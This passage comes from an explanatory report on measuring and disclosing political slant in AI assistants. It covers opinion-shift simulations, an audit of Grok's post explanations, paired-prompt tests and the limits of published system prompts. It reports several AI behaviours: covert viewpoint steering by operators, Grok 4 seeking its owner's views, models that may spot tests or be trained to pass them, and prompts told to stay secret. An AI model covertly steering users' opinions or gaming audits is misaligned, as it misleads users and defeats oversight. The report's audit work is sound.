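| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The same tool can move the average opinion across the midpoint or leave it on its original side, depending on how stubborn users are, which nobody has measured on a real platform. Experiments and real-world data support the general form of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but they don't show how stubborn people on X or LinkedIn are about abortion.

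A high amplification factor also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in opinion. If the tool in the example were much weaker, with m = 0.95, the factor would rise to 2.09, but the one-off bias would fall to 0.0125 and the final shift to less than 0.03. A strong tool with m = 0.5 would have a factor of only 1.08 but a final shift of 0.13, because most of a strong tool's effect comes from the first edit and the network adds less.

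The direction of the shift depends on where the population starts as well as on the tool. A tool that pulls posts towards 0.6 leans in favour of a proposal but would lower support in a group whose average is already 0.7. A tool that aims for 0.5 would also pull that group towards the middle. An operator that set ν at the midpoint and called the tool neutral would therefore still change the balance of opinion wherever the public isn't evenly split.

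The model may understate the effect because it includes the tool's changes to what readers see but not any change in the writer's own opinion. In the autocomplete experiments, writers' opinions shifted too.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the idea under less idealized conditions by running simulations on the connections between real users of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The simulated tool followed the pattern of edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real texts on each topic, instead of the straight-line formula. Only some users had the tool, and they used it for every post.

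The researchers assigned the users' opinions at random. Supporters started at around 0.75 and opponents at around 0.25, so with 40% supporters the average was 0.45, as in the worked example. On abortion, the average stayed below the midpoint when nobody used the tool and became more favourable as a larger share of users had it. Across topics, the more Gemma biased individual posts, the further the average moved in the same direction. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side.

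Across the levels of stubbornness and mixes of supporters and opponents that the researchers tested, the shift in average opinion was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias (9.2 times in the paper's first version). This maximum is a ratio, not the absolute size of the shift. In the straight-line formula, the factor can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a value of 8.9 would require people to give their own starting opinions only about a tenth of the weight. The simulated networks are more complicated than the formula, but their shifts also grew as users became less stubborn.

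The average opinion always settled, even though some individuals on the Twitter and Google Plus networks kept changing their minds when stubbornness was low. The researchers also tried a version in which people became less likely to use the tool as their opinions grew more extreme. Surprisingly, the average moved further in the tool's direction as this reluctance increased, possibly because the tool also tones down some of the strongest posts on its own side, and leaving them unedited helps that side.

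These results show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes. The connections were real, but the opinions and the way they changed were simulated. People tend to follow others who agree with them, which random assignment doesn't account for, and the simulations leave out news events, traditional media and the ranking systems that decide which posts people see. A round has no fixed length, so the results can't show whether a shift would take weeks or decades.

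The experiments on individuals also give some reason to expect less movement than the simulations show. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, covert steering barely changed opinions and showed no clear sign of building up. The study tested people talking one-to-one with a chatbot, so it doesn't rule out an effect that builds up between people. Still, a simulated user with λ = 0.3 gives 70% of the weight to other people's posts in every round, and few real people are likely to be so easily moved on abortion. The claim about manipulating opinion "at scale" in the title of Wachter and colleagues' summary is therefore much better supported as a warning than as a finding. Tsirtsis and colleagues themselves call for a large study of users on a real platform.

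### Who would use the tool

In most of the simulations, 60% of users put every post through the tool. LinkedIn's experience suggests that this share is far too high for a button supplied by a platform. Few members used LinkedIn's post-improving feature, the main commercial example behind the rewriting test. In June 2025 LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said people avoided the feature because they did not want their posts to sound AI-written (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*).

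LinkedIn has since removed its post enhancement tool. The company announced the decision on 30 July 2026, along with a button for reporting "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-written posts. The replacement, Post Proofreader, is for paying members. It marks each suggested change in the draft, and the writer decides whether to apply it. LinkedIn presents the new tool as a way to improve a post's language without generating ideas that didn't come from the user (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*). The company said it was concerned about slop, and there is no sign that it acted because of political slant.

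But people who don't use the button may still write posts with an outside assistant and paste them in. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and most posts on LinkedIn are probably about work, not abortion or gun control, but the figures suggest that many people use AI this way.

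For opinion to shift in the network model, edits must push in the same direction, but they could come from several tools. The AI models in the rewriting test mostly leaned the same way, so people using rival assistants could still pull a conversation towards the same side. The bias would then come from the assistants' developers and operators, and the social network could do little about it by changing its own tools.

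### The audit of "Explain this post"

On X, users can press a button to have Grok explain someone else's post, which affects what they take from it. The network model covers both this tool and those that rewrite a post before it is published, since in each case readers receive an altered version of the original opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so the researchers sent them to a Grok model through xAI's developer service, with web search and X search switched on. They collected five answers per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion rights, opposing them, or neutral.

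For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims took the post's side and 10% took the other side. For pro-life posts, more than half took the post's side and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised this with two measures:

- Support bias is how much more often Grok backed a pro-life post than a pro-choice post. It was 0.24, or 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.09 to 0.38.
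- Opposition bias is how much more often Grok contradicted a pro-choice post than a pro-life post. It was 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08.

Grok's lean came mostly from agreeing with one side more often, and much less from arguing with the other. A reader who looked only for hostile explanations would have missed most of it.

X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The first guideline, on relevant context and backstory, made more of the claims neutral. The fourth, on scientific studies and data, made fewer neutral. Only the third increased both biases. It instructed Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about an unpopular opinion.)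 It raised the support bias by 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05 (interval 0.02 to 0.08). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

That comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it changes one sentence and holds everything else constant. It also addresses much of the concern about using a language model as the judge. Even if GPT-5.4 were too quick to label claims as pro-life, it would make the same mistake with and without the guideline, so its bias could not easily explain the difference. However, a claim could count towards the bias and still be true. Several of the examples that taught GPT-5.4 how to sort claims are statistics, including one that compares a woman's risk of dying from an abortion with her risk of dying in childbirth and counts as support for abortion. The audit measured which side the claims helped and did not check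 whether they were accurate.

The size of the bias on X is less certain. The researchers rebuilt the feature from its published instructions, and the live button may use a different model or extra instructions. Willison found that xAI had blamed a sentence missing from its published prompt history, so the rebuilt and live versions may not match. The posts also dated from 2016 and covered a single topic. The same guideline might have little effect, or the opposite effect, on posts about nuclear energy, depending on which view Grok treats as mainstream. No one measured whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

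It is unclear whether the guideline counts as viewpoint steering. Someone at X or xAI chose the sentence deliberately, but the study contains no evidence that they wanted it to favour the pro-life side. The sentence mentions neither abortion nor politics. Anyone could have read it on GitHub, but researchers found its effect on abortion posts only by comparing Grok's answers with and without it.

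## Measuring political slant in an assistant

A single answer rarely shows political slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. A sentence that ends with the good reception leaves a better impression than one that ends with the controversy, though both report the same facts and neither is unfair. The slant shows only if the assistant keeps giving one party's speeches the kinder ending. Measuring it therefore requires many answers, a way to score them, and a view of what an unslanted assistant would do, the part researchers disagree about most.

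### Questionnaires and writing tasks

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and scores people on economic and social preferences. A Pew Research Center quiz has 16 questions and places people on one line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". According to *MillStone* (2025), studies using compass-style quizzes have generally found that models are left of centre in US terms.

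A quiz records which option a model picks when it is forced to choose, but D'Avenia and Basile (2025) found that irrelevant details in the prompt shift Political Compass answers. A model may also detect that a multiple-choice quiz is a test and answer it differently from a user's question. The rewriting test also showed that a model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it edits other people's posts.

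*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* gave models political quizzes, compared their wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, classified the policies they recommended, and scored how warmly they wrote about politicians. Most assistants leaned left on all four measures. This is better evidence than any quiz alone, because the methods have different flaws.

Researchers can also test models on the kinds of tasks that users give them. The best-known test of this type, IssueBench, combines issues and request templates from logs of real conversations into 2.49 million prompts, such as "Write an essay about" followed by a topic. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, checked whether the templates distort the result. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini about three policy issues and three international conflicts, using both templates and more natural prompts that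 another model had written to imitate real ones. Three other models, from China, Europe and the United States, rated each answer from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral.

Answers to a neutral template requesting information about climate change leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action, compared with 0.39 for natural prompts. The template referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to have given the model a cue that the problem is serious. Most of the apparent slant came from the wording of the questions. Across 18 comparisons with neutral prompts, answers to templated requests were 0.48 points from neutral on average, against 0.07 for natural ones.

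Chalkidis also argues that a one-sided essay written on request mainly shows that the model follows instructions. Requests for information or opinions were more revealing. GPT-5.4 mini moved towards users whose wording favoured Ukraine, but not towards those whose wording favoured Russia. On most topics, it moved towards users only when they favoured the side it already leaned towards. A test with only neutral questions would miss this form of slant.

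### Matched pairs and a worked example

A paired-prompt test makes the same request on behalf of two opposing sides and compares how well the assistant serves each. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, neither answer looks strange alone, but the two treat different religions differently. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

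The method works only if the two requests are equivalent. Christianity and Islam have different histories, as do Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, so a fair writer might not treat the two subjects in either pair identically. Requests to argue for and against the same policy avoid much of this difficulty.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose an auditor gives an assistant 200 matched pairs. The assistant serves side A better in 50, side B better in 20, and neither side better in 130.

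net slant = (50 − 20) / 200 = 0.15, or 15 points towards A

Calculating the margin of error starts with scoring each pair as +1, −1 or 0. The scores average 0.15, and their squares average 70/200, or 0.35.

standard error = √((0.35 − 0.15²) / 200) ≈ 0.040

The 95% interval is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 23 points. The lean is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided the auditor chose suitable topics.

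Now suppose half the pairs were about social issues and half about economics. On the 100 social pairs, the assistant favoured A in 45 and B in 5. On the 100 economic pairs, it favoured A in 5 and B in 15. The same assistant, behaving in exactly the same way, would get very different scores from tests with other mixes of topics:

| Topics in the test | Favour A | Favour B | Neither | Net slant | 95% interval |
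|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half social, half economic | 50 | 20 | 130 | 15 | 7 to 23 |
| Three-quarters economic | 30 | 25 | 145 | 2.5 | −5 to 10 |
| Three-quarters social | 70 | 15 | 115 | 27.5 | 19 to 36 |

Both alternative scores fall outside the original interval because it accounts only for chance variation in which pairs are drawn from a given mix. It may understate even that variation. If the 200 pairs covered just 20 topics, with ten wordings of each, results within a topic would tend to be similar. A correlation of 0.3 between them would nearly double the standard error and widen the interval to about 0 to 30.

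Some tests report the share of pairs in which the assistant treated both sides alike, which is 65% here. This share shows how often treatment is unequal but not which side benefits. An assistant that favoured A in 35 pairs and B in another 35 would also score 65%, despite having no net slant.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's even-handedness score is the share of prompt pairs for which a model's two answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

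The test also measured how often each model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. Without the refusal measure, an assistant that refused every request would look perfectly even-handed.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test. It acknowledged that the topics were mostly American, that each conversation lasted one turn, and that every pair counted equally however much the public cared about the issue. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Claude ran with its latest system prompt, which contained instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no system prompt. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change the result. The GPT-5 and Gemini scores therefore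 apply to the models without a system prompt, and the assistants people use may do better or worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded its own answers, though this seems to have mattered less than one might fear. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the even-handedness judgements in a subsample, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. But graders that agree can still make the same errors. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but ignored the request. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how harshly a grader marks evasive answers.

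OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

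These numbers are useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but it is hard to say what a score of 0.1 means for a user. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The company found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That could be due to a slant in the models or to the questions themselves, which differed in more than their politics. The liberal question about the border described its militarisation as racist and mentioned dying children, while the conservative one referred to an invasion and proposed sending the military.

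OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people are not asking about politics, so this figure understates how often political responses show bias. If one response in a hundred were political (an invented figure), an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

Anthropic has kept testing its models for slant. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) treats addressing political bias as part of the company's preparation for the US midterm elections. Political even-handedness also now has its own section in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes their results on bias and integrity as similar to those of earlier models.

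In May 2026, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley reran Anthropic's test and got less reassuring results. They compared the test with two measures of their own, based on 50 pairs of politically matched subjects. The first, matched framing, is high when a model uses the same tone, caveats and burden of proof for both subjects in a pair. The second, helpfulness, is high when the model engages with each request instead of hedging.

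| Model | Matched framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after special training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

Models that score about 90% on Anthropic's test score only about 40% on framing, so a model can help both sides and still write about them in different tones. The framing scores are also lower because the judge was stricter, checking for 38 rhetorical techniques and giving one of three grades. The judge was GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, but the ranking held when other leading models judged instead.

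Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4 six months earlier. The model may have become less even-handed, but the runs also used different graders and perhaps different system prompts. Without a fixed procedure, no one can tell which of these caused the drop.

### What users notice

Researchers can ask the public to rate a model's slant instead of trusting another model to grade it. The survey mentioned earlier, in which an instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, collected about 180,000 ratings from 10,007 Americans. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of 30 topics.

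Ratings show whether people on each side feel fairly treated, which a technical test can't. Stray's proposed approval standard also relies on them. But people are poor at spotting slant in their own favour, as the 2023 autocomplete experiment showed. The Democrats' ratings are therefore the most persuasive part of the survey, because Democrats noticed a lean towards their own side.

A rating of political slant measures the rater's perception. Someone who holds a false belief may see an accurate correction as bias, and someone who reads one answer at a time can't see that the other side got a warmer answer.

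### What an assistant cites

The sources an assistant retrieves need a separate test. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran such a test before the 2026 midterms. Its analysts put election questions to seven chatbots and looked for links to 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

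ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's figure is 17 out of 24, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but 24 answers each are too few to rank the chatbots in between reliably.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so a chatbot that picked local-looking articles at random would also have cited them more. The 24-point gap is therefore not a reliable measure of a slant to the left.

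A citation audit needs a baseline for this reason, and a search engine working from the same web is a natural one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search results and linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates to search engines.

Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that, in answers about the midterms, ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The network appeared in 19 ChatGPT responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's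 *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The abundance of partisan articles therefore explains only part of the problem, because an operator can filter them out.

OpenAI's bias evaluation left out web search, so it could not have caught any of this. NewsGuard's audit did not measure whether voters believed the answers. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

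Some audits count slant together with other faults. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models with panels of experts, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure is almost useless as a measure of slant, since a wrong date and a partisan argument both count as failures.

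### When one side is wrong

All these tests need a standard, and there are at least four candidates. The earlier claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, which most academic economists reject, shows how they differ. An assistant held to equal treatment should argue as well for the claim as against it. One held to the public's midpoint might say that tax cuts recover a good part of their cost. One held to expert consensus should say that they don't pay for themselves. One held to accuracy should follow the evidence, which will usually support the experts but could one day show that they were mistaken.

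On a question of values, such as whether abortion is wrong, expert consensus and accuracy offer little guidance, and equal treatment is an appealing default. These standards conflict when a political dispute depends on a fact that one side has wrong. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that models told to argue for an assigned side sometimes abandon it when the facts contradict it. In a paired-prompt test, a model that did this would score lower because it was accurate. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to make the best case for "most viewpoints", but none of the three measures in its test checks whether the answers are true.

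Phan and colleagues cite work by Fulay and others, which found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. That result could mean that the left is correct more often on the topics tested, or that the "true" statements in the training data favoured the left's concerns. A slant score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The public's midpoint is also a difficult standard to use, because it moves with opinion and, as Phan and colleagues point out, need not be the position people would agree on. They suggest aiming for the view of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate before making recommendations, and mention using language models to simulate one. A simulated assembly could reintroduce the models' own slant.

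David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, made the most developed attempt to separate slant from accuracy in a 2026 article in *Theory and Society*. They distinguish viewpoint preference, a tendency to describe one side more favourably whatever the facts, from epistemic integrity, which covers accurate recall, fair weighing of evidence and well-calibrated forecasts. Their funding proposal, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, combines the two:

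ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

A model with a preference of 0.4 and an integrity of 0.75 would have a bias of 0.1. If its integrity were perfect, its bias would be zero however strongly it favoured one side, because its preference would reflect the evidence.

The formula expresses the idea clearly but would be a risky audit score. A model could score high on integrity by answering thousands of questions about chemistry and history well, yet be careless about immigration. The multiplication would then shrink the bias the auditor was looking for. A centrist model with no regard for truth would score zero. Both problems would be smaller if auditors calculated integrity for each topic and published it separately.

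Rozado and Tetlock's "turnabout" tests are more useful in practice. They give a model the same evidence twice, changing only the political label, and check whether its judgement changes. In a 2026 update, Rozado reports results for thirty models. When the models assessed proofs, computer code, paintings or CVs, attaching a left-wing or right-wing person's name to the work produced only a modest tilt to the left, which was smaller in more capable models. When the evidence itself concerned politics, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the tilt was larger and was no smaller in more capable models. Instructions to ignore political cues only partly reduced the tilt. The team has not yet given the same tasks to people, so nobody knows whether the models are more biased than a typical human judge.

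These tests assume that the political label should make no difference. That is plainly right for a mathematical proof but less clearly so for a news report, where the publisher's record is a reason to trust or doubt the content. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that ignoring the source of a claim is a substantive policy rather than a neutral default. A turnabout test on news sources therefore needs publishers with similar records for accuracy, or it will penalise the assistant for sensible caution.

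An auditor can keep the evidence about an assistant's answers separate from the choice of which standard the assistant ought to meet, which no measurement can settle. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark for questions about parties and elections, does this by having its judges answer only yes-or-no questions about what an answer contains. They record, for instance, whether it praises a party's position, softens the party's language or presents the party's views as fact. Scoring happens afterwards, so people who disagree about the standard could apply different scoring rules to the same records.

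### Independent audits as a policy

Developers have the best access to their systems, but they choose their own topics, standards and when to publish, and they have interests of their own. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from some companies play down their makers' controversies, though it found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The pattern did not show in ordinary conversations, only in statistical tests of moderate to large size. The same study points to a tension in Anthropic's behaviour specification, under which Claude should be even-handed about politics and also avoid risking harm to Anthropic's reputation. A company is poorly placed to judge how its own model handles that tension.

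Governments also have a stake in the results. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future commission with power over accuracy could call a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety deceptive. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* concludes that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and government, and recommends using experts from both parties. But Forum AI sells this kind of evaluation, and an auditor that depends on fees or publicity has its own incentives. It might be better to have several auditors with different funding score the same answers. Any disagreement would show readers how much the result depended on the auditor.

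The access auditors need depends on what they are trying to show. Anyone with an account can look for slant in a public assistant, and should test the product itself, because the underlying model can behave differently without the product's system prompt and search tools. Auditors who want to identify steering would also need internal records, including past system prompts and the guidelines for raters. OpenAI's estimate of slant in real conversations required access to users' chats. A company could let auditors analyse such chats on its own premises without handing over personal data.

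An annual audit would be of limited use for a product whose instructions can change in minutes. An audit in April 2025 would have missed the Grok edit in May. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, and that answers also vary with a user's location, language and subscription. Small, frequent tests would help, but if an auditor ran 200 pairs each week on an assistant like the invented one above, the difference between two weeks would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A large, sudden shift would usually show up, but detecting a slow drift would take months of pooled results. Auditors could then run a full audit after each new model or large shift.

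Operators could also train for the test. Phan and colleagues used roughly 1,000 training prompts to raise the small Qwen model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading model they tried. The improvement was real, since they had not trained on Anthropic's questions and the model also improved on other measures. Even then, when scored on framing, it treated both sides alike only 61.5% of the time. An operator that cared only about the published number could reach the same score with less real improvement.

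Templated questions make a test easier for a model to spot. In Chalkidis's study, models could distinguish templated prompts from natural ones much more sharply than people could. He did not show that models behave better when they spot a test, but an operator could deliberately build a system that does. Auditors can respond by writing realistic questions, keeping the current set secret and replacing it often. However, outsiders can't object to a biased choice of topics they haven't seen. Publishing each retired set of questions, along with the answers and grading instructions, would partly solve this.

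The last choice is between publishing results and setting a pass mark. A pass mark is simple to enforce and gives operators a reason to fix a slant, but it rewards shortcuts. Phan and colleagues found that training a model only for matched framing makes it hedge everything, while training only for helpfulness makes it adopt whatever view the user's request implies. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, framing improved, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

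Publishing results by topic and method would let readers apply their own standard and help regulators check a company's claims. A legal threshold would put more pressure on an operator whose users like its slant, but it would also turn every dispute about method into a dispute about who may sell an assistant. With a limit of 10 points, the invented assistant would pass the test that is mostly about economics and fail the other two, so whoever chose the topics would decide the outcome.

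## What a disclosure could contain and what it would reveal

Suppose a country is debating whether to raise income tax on high earners. A social network has an "improve my post" button that runs on another company's model, and it wants users' posts to come out against the rise. As the operator, it has at least four ways to do this:

- It can add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "when a post mentions tax, bring out the effect on jobs and investment".
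- It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, in this case posts rewritten to oppose the rise.
- It can filter sources. If the tool looks up facts to add to a post, the operator can block research groups that favour the rise.
- It can try several models and choose one whose rewrites already lean against the rise, without altering anything.

All four methods count as viewpoint steering, and the user sees much the same post each time, one that argues a little harder against the tax than the draft did. The table shows which methods each disclosure would expose.

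| What the operator publishes | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Filtered sources | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, if complete and current | No | Only if the filter is in the prompt | No |
| Behaviour specification | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it |
| Model card | Rarely | That it happened, seldom why | No | The model's name, perhaps its test results |
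| Training sources | No | Yes, if the examples are included | Only if the list covers sources the tool looks up | Hints at most |
| Slant scores | The effect, not the cause | The effect, not the cause | The effect, not the cause | The effect, not the cause |
| Statement of political aims | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it |
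| Notice beside each suggestion | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it | If the operator admits it |

Operators write specifications, statements and notices for the public and can leave out whatever they want to hide. A system prompt or a set of training examples is harder to fake, because the operator needs the real one to make the tool work. But an operator that has to publish its prompt can steer the tool by another method, such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes days, compared with minutes for editing a prompt, and needs more skill, so a duty to publish prompts might deter casual steering without stopping a determined operator.

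### Published prompts

A published system prompt gives the operator's exact words. A researcher with access to the same model can test a suspicious line by running the model with and without it, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's instructions. Reading the prompt may not be enough to spot a slant. A reader could mistake the tax instruction above for ordinary advice about economics because it doesn't specify which side to take.

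Few large developers publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight companies and lists published prompts for only two, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems.

Anthropic has posted the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it logs the changes. Willison split the archive into separate files to compare versions, and described what changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Two gaps would matter in the tax example. The published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and a company could put a rule about sources in the description of a search tool. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. A writing tool that uses the API has its own prompt, which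 outsiders see only if the tool's operator publishes it.

xAI's GitHub repository covered five sets of prompts in November 2025, including those for the Grok bot on X, the "Explain this post" feature, and the text that xAI itself adds when business customers use Grok. That last item is unusual and useful, since it lets an operator see instructions that the developer has placed above its own.

The repository may not always match the prompts xAI deploys. In July 2025, xAI staff were updating it by hand, a process Willison called inadequate in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* after noticing the gap in the prompt history described earlier. He suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would also make changes public sooner. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a week of edits from the same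 month. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it put a similar line back. On 15 July it added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The instruction of 15 July was a response to a slant in Grok 4, which often searched X for Musk's position first when users asked what it thought about a controversial subject. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should align with the company or its owner. If so, reading the earlier prompt would probably not have revealed the slant.

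Users also cannot check a prompt by asking the assistant for it. When someone asked Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, it replied that it could not show its prompt and that its instructions forbade it. Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction. He later added that it might be a display fault, and that what appeared to be Heavy's prompt might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

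By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat systems. It isn't clear whether he thought xAI had stopped publishing its prompts or he no longer counted its repository. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its coding agent, including the prompts, and Willison (2026) noticed that one prompt included an instruction not to reveal its contents.

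### How reliably a prompt controls the model

Publishing a system prompt is useful only if the prompt reliably affects what the model does. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) looked for evidence of this in 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. They sorted the papers' claims by the system prompt's intended goal, such as safety, stable behaviour or better performance, and found both supporting and critical claims for every goal. One paper described an assistant as "governed entirely by the system prompt", while another concluded that the effect of giving a model a role "might largely be random".

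Some of the disagreement probably comes from the papers testing different things. Setting a tone is easier than enforcing a rule against a user who is trying to break it. The review collected claims and did not rerun the experiments, so it can't give a failure rate. Many of the models in those papers are also now old. Still, several of the problems it describes bear on the tax example. Models tend to lose track of instructions in long conversations, but this matters little for a button that rewrites one short post. Some models follow values from their training more reliably than values written into a prompt, so a model trained to be even-handed might not fully follow the tax instruction. Small changes in a prompt's wording or order can also change the result.

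A prompt can therefore have a large effect that readers can't judge from its text. In the rewriting test, for example, nobody could have worked out from the added ideological text alone how far it would shift the models' edits. Neumann and her co-authors warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a well-worded prompt satisfies a rule while the system behaves differently. An operator could accurately disclose that its prompt says "be fair to both sides on tax", but run that prompt on a model it had fine-tuned to oppose the tax rise.

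They also point out that a product can have several layers of instructions. The developer and the operator each write some, and the user may add more, often without seeing what the others wrote. Even if the social network published its full prompt, readers would still not have the developer's instructions. The slant might come from either, or from how the two interact.

### Behaviour specifications and what operators must reveal

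A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to act in general, but it does not show whether they act that way. It is more stable than a prompt and easier to read, and critics can hold the developer to it. If a specification promises balance on tax and a paired-prompt test shows that the model favours one side, critics can ask the developer to explain the difference.

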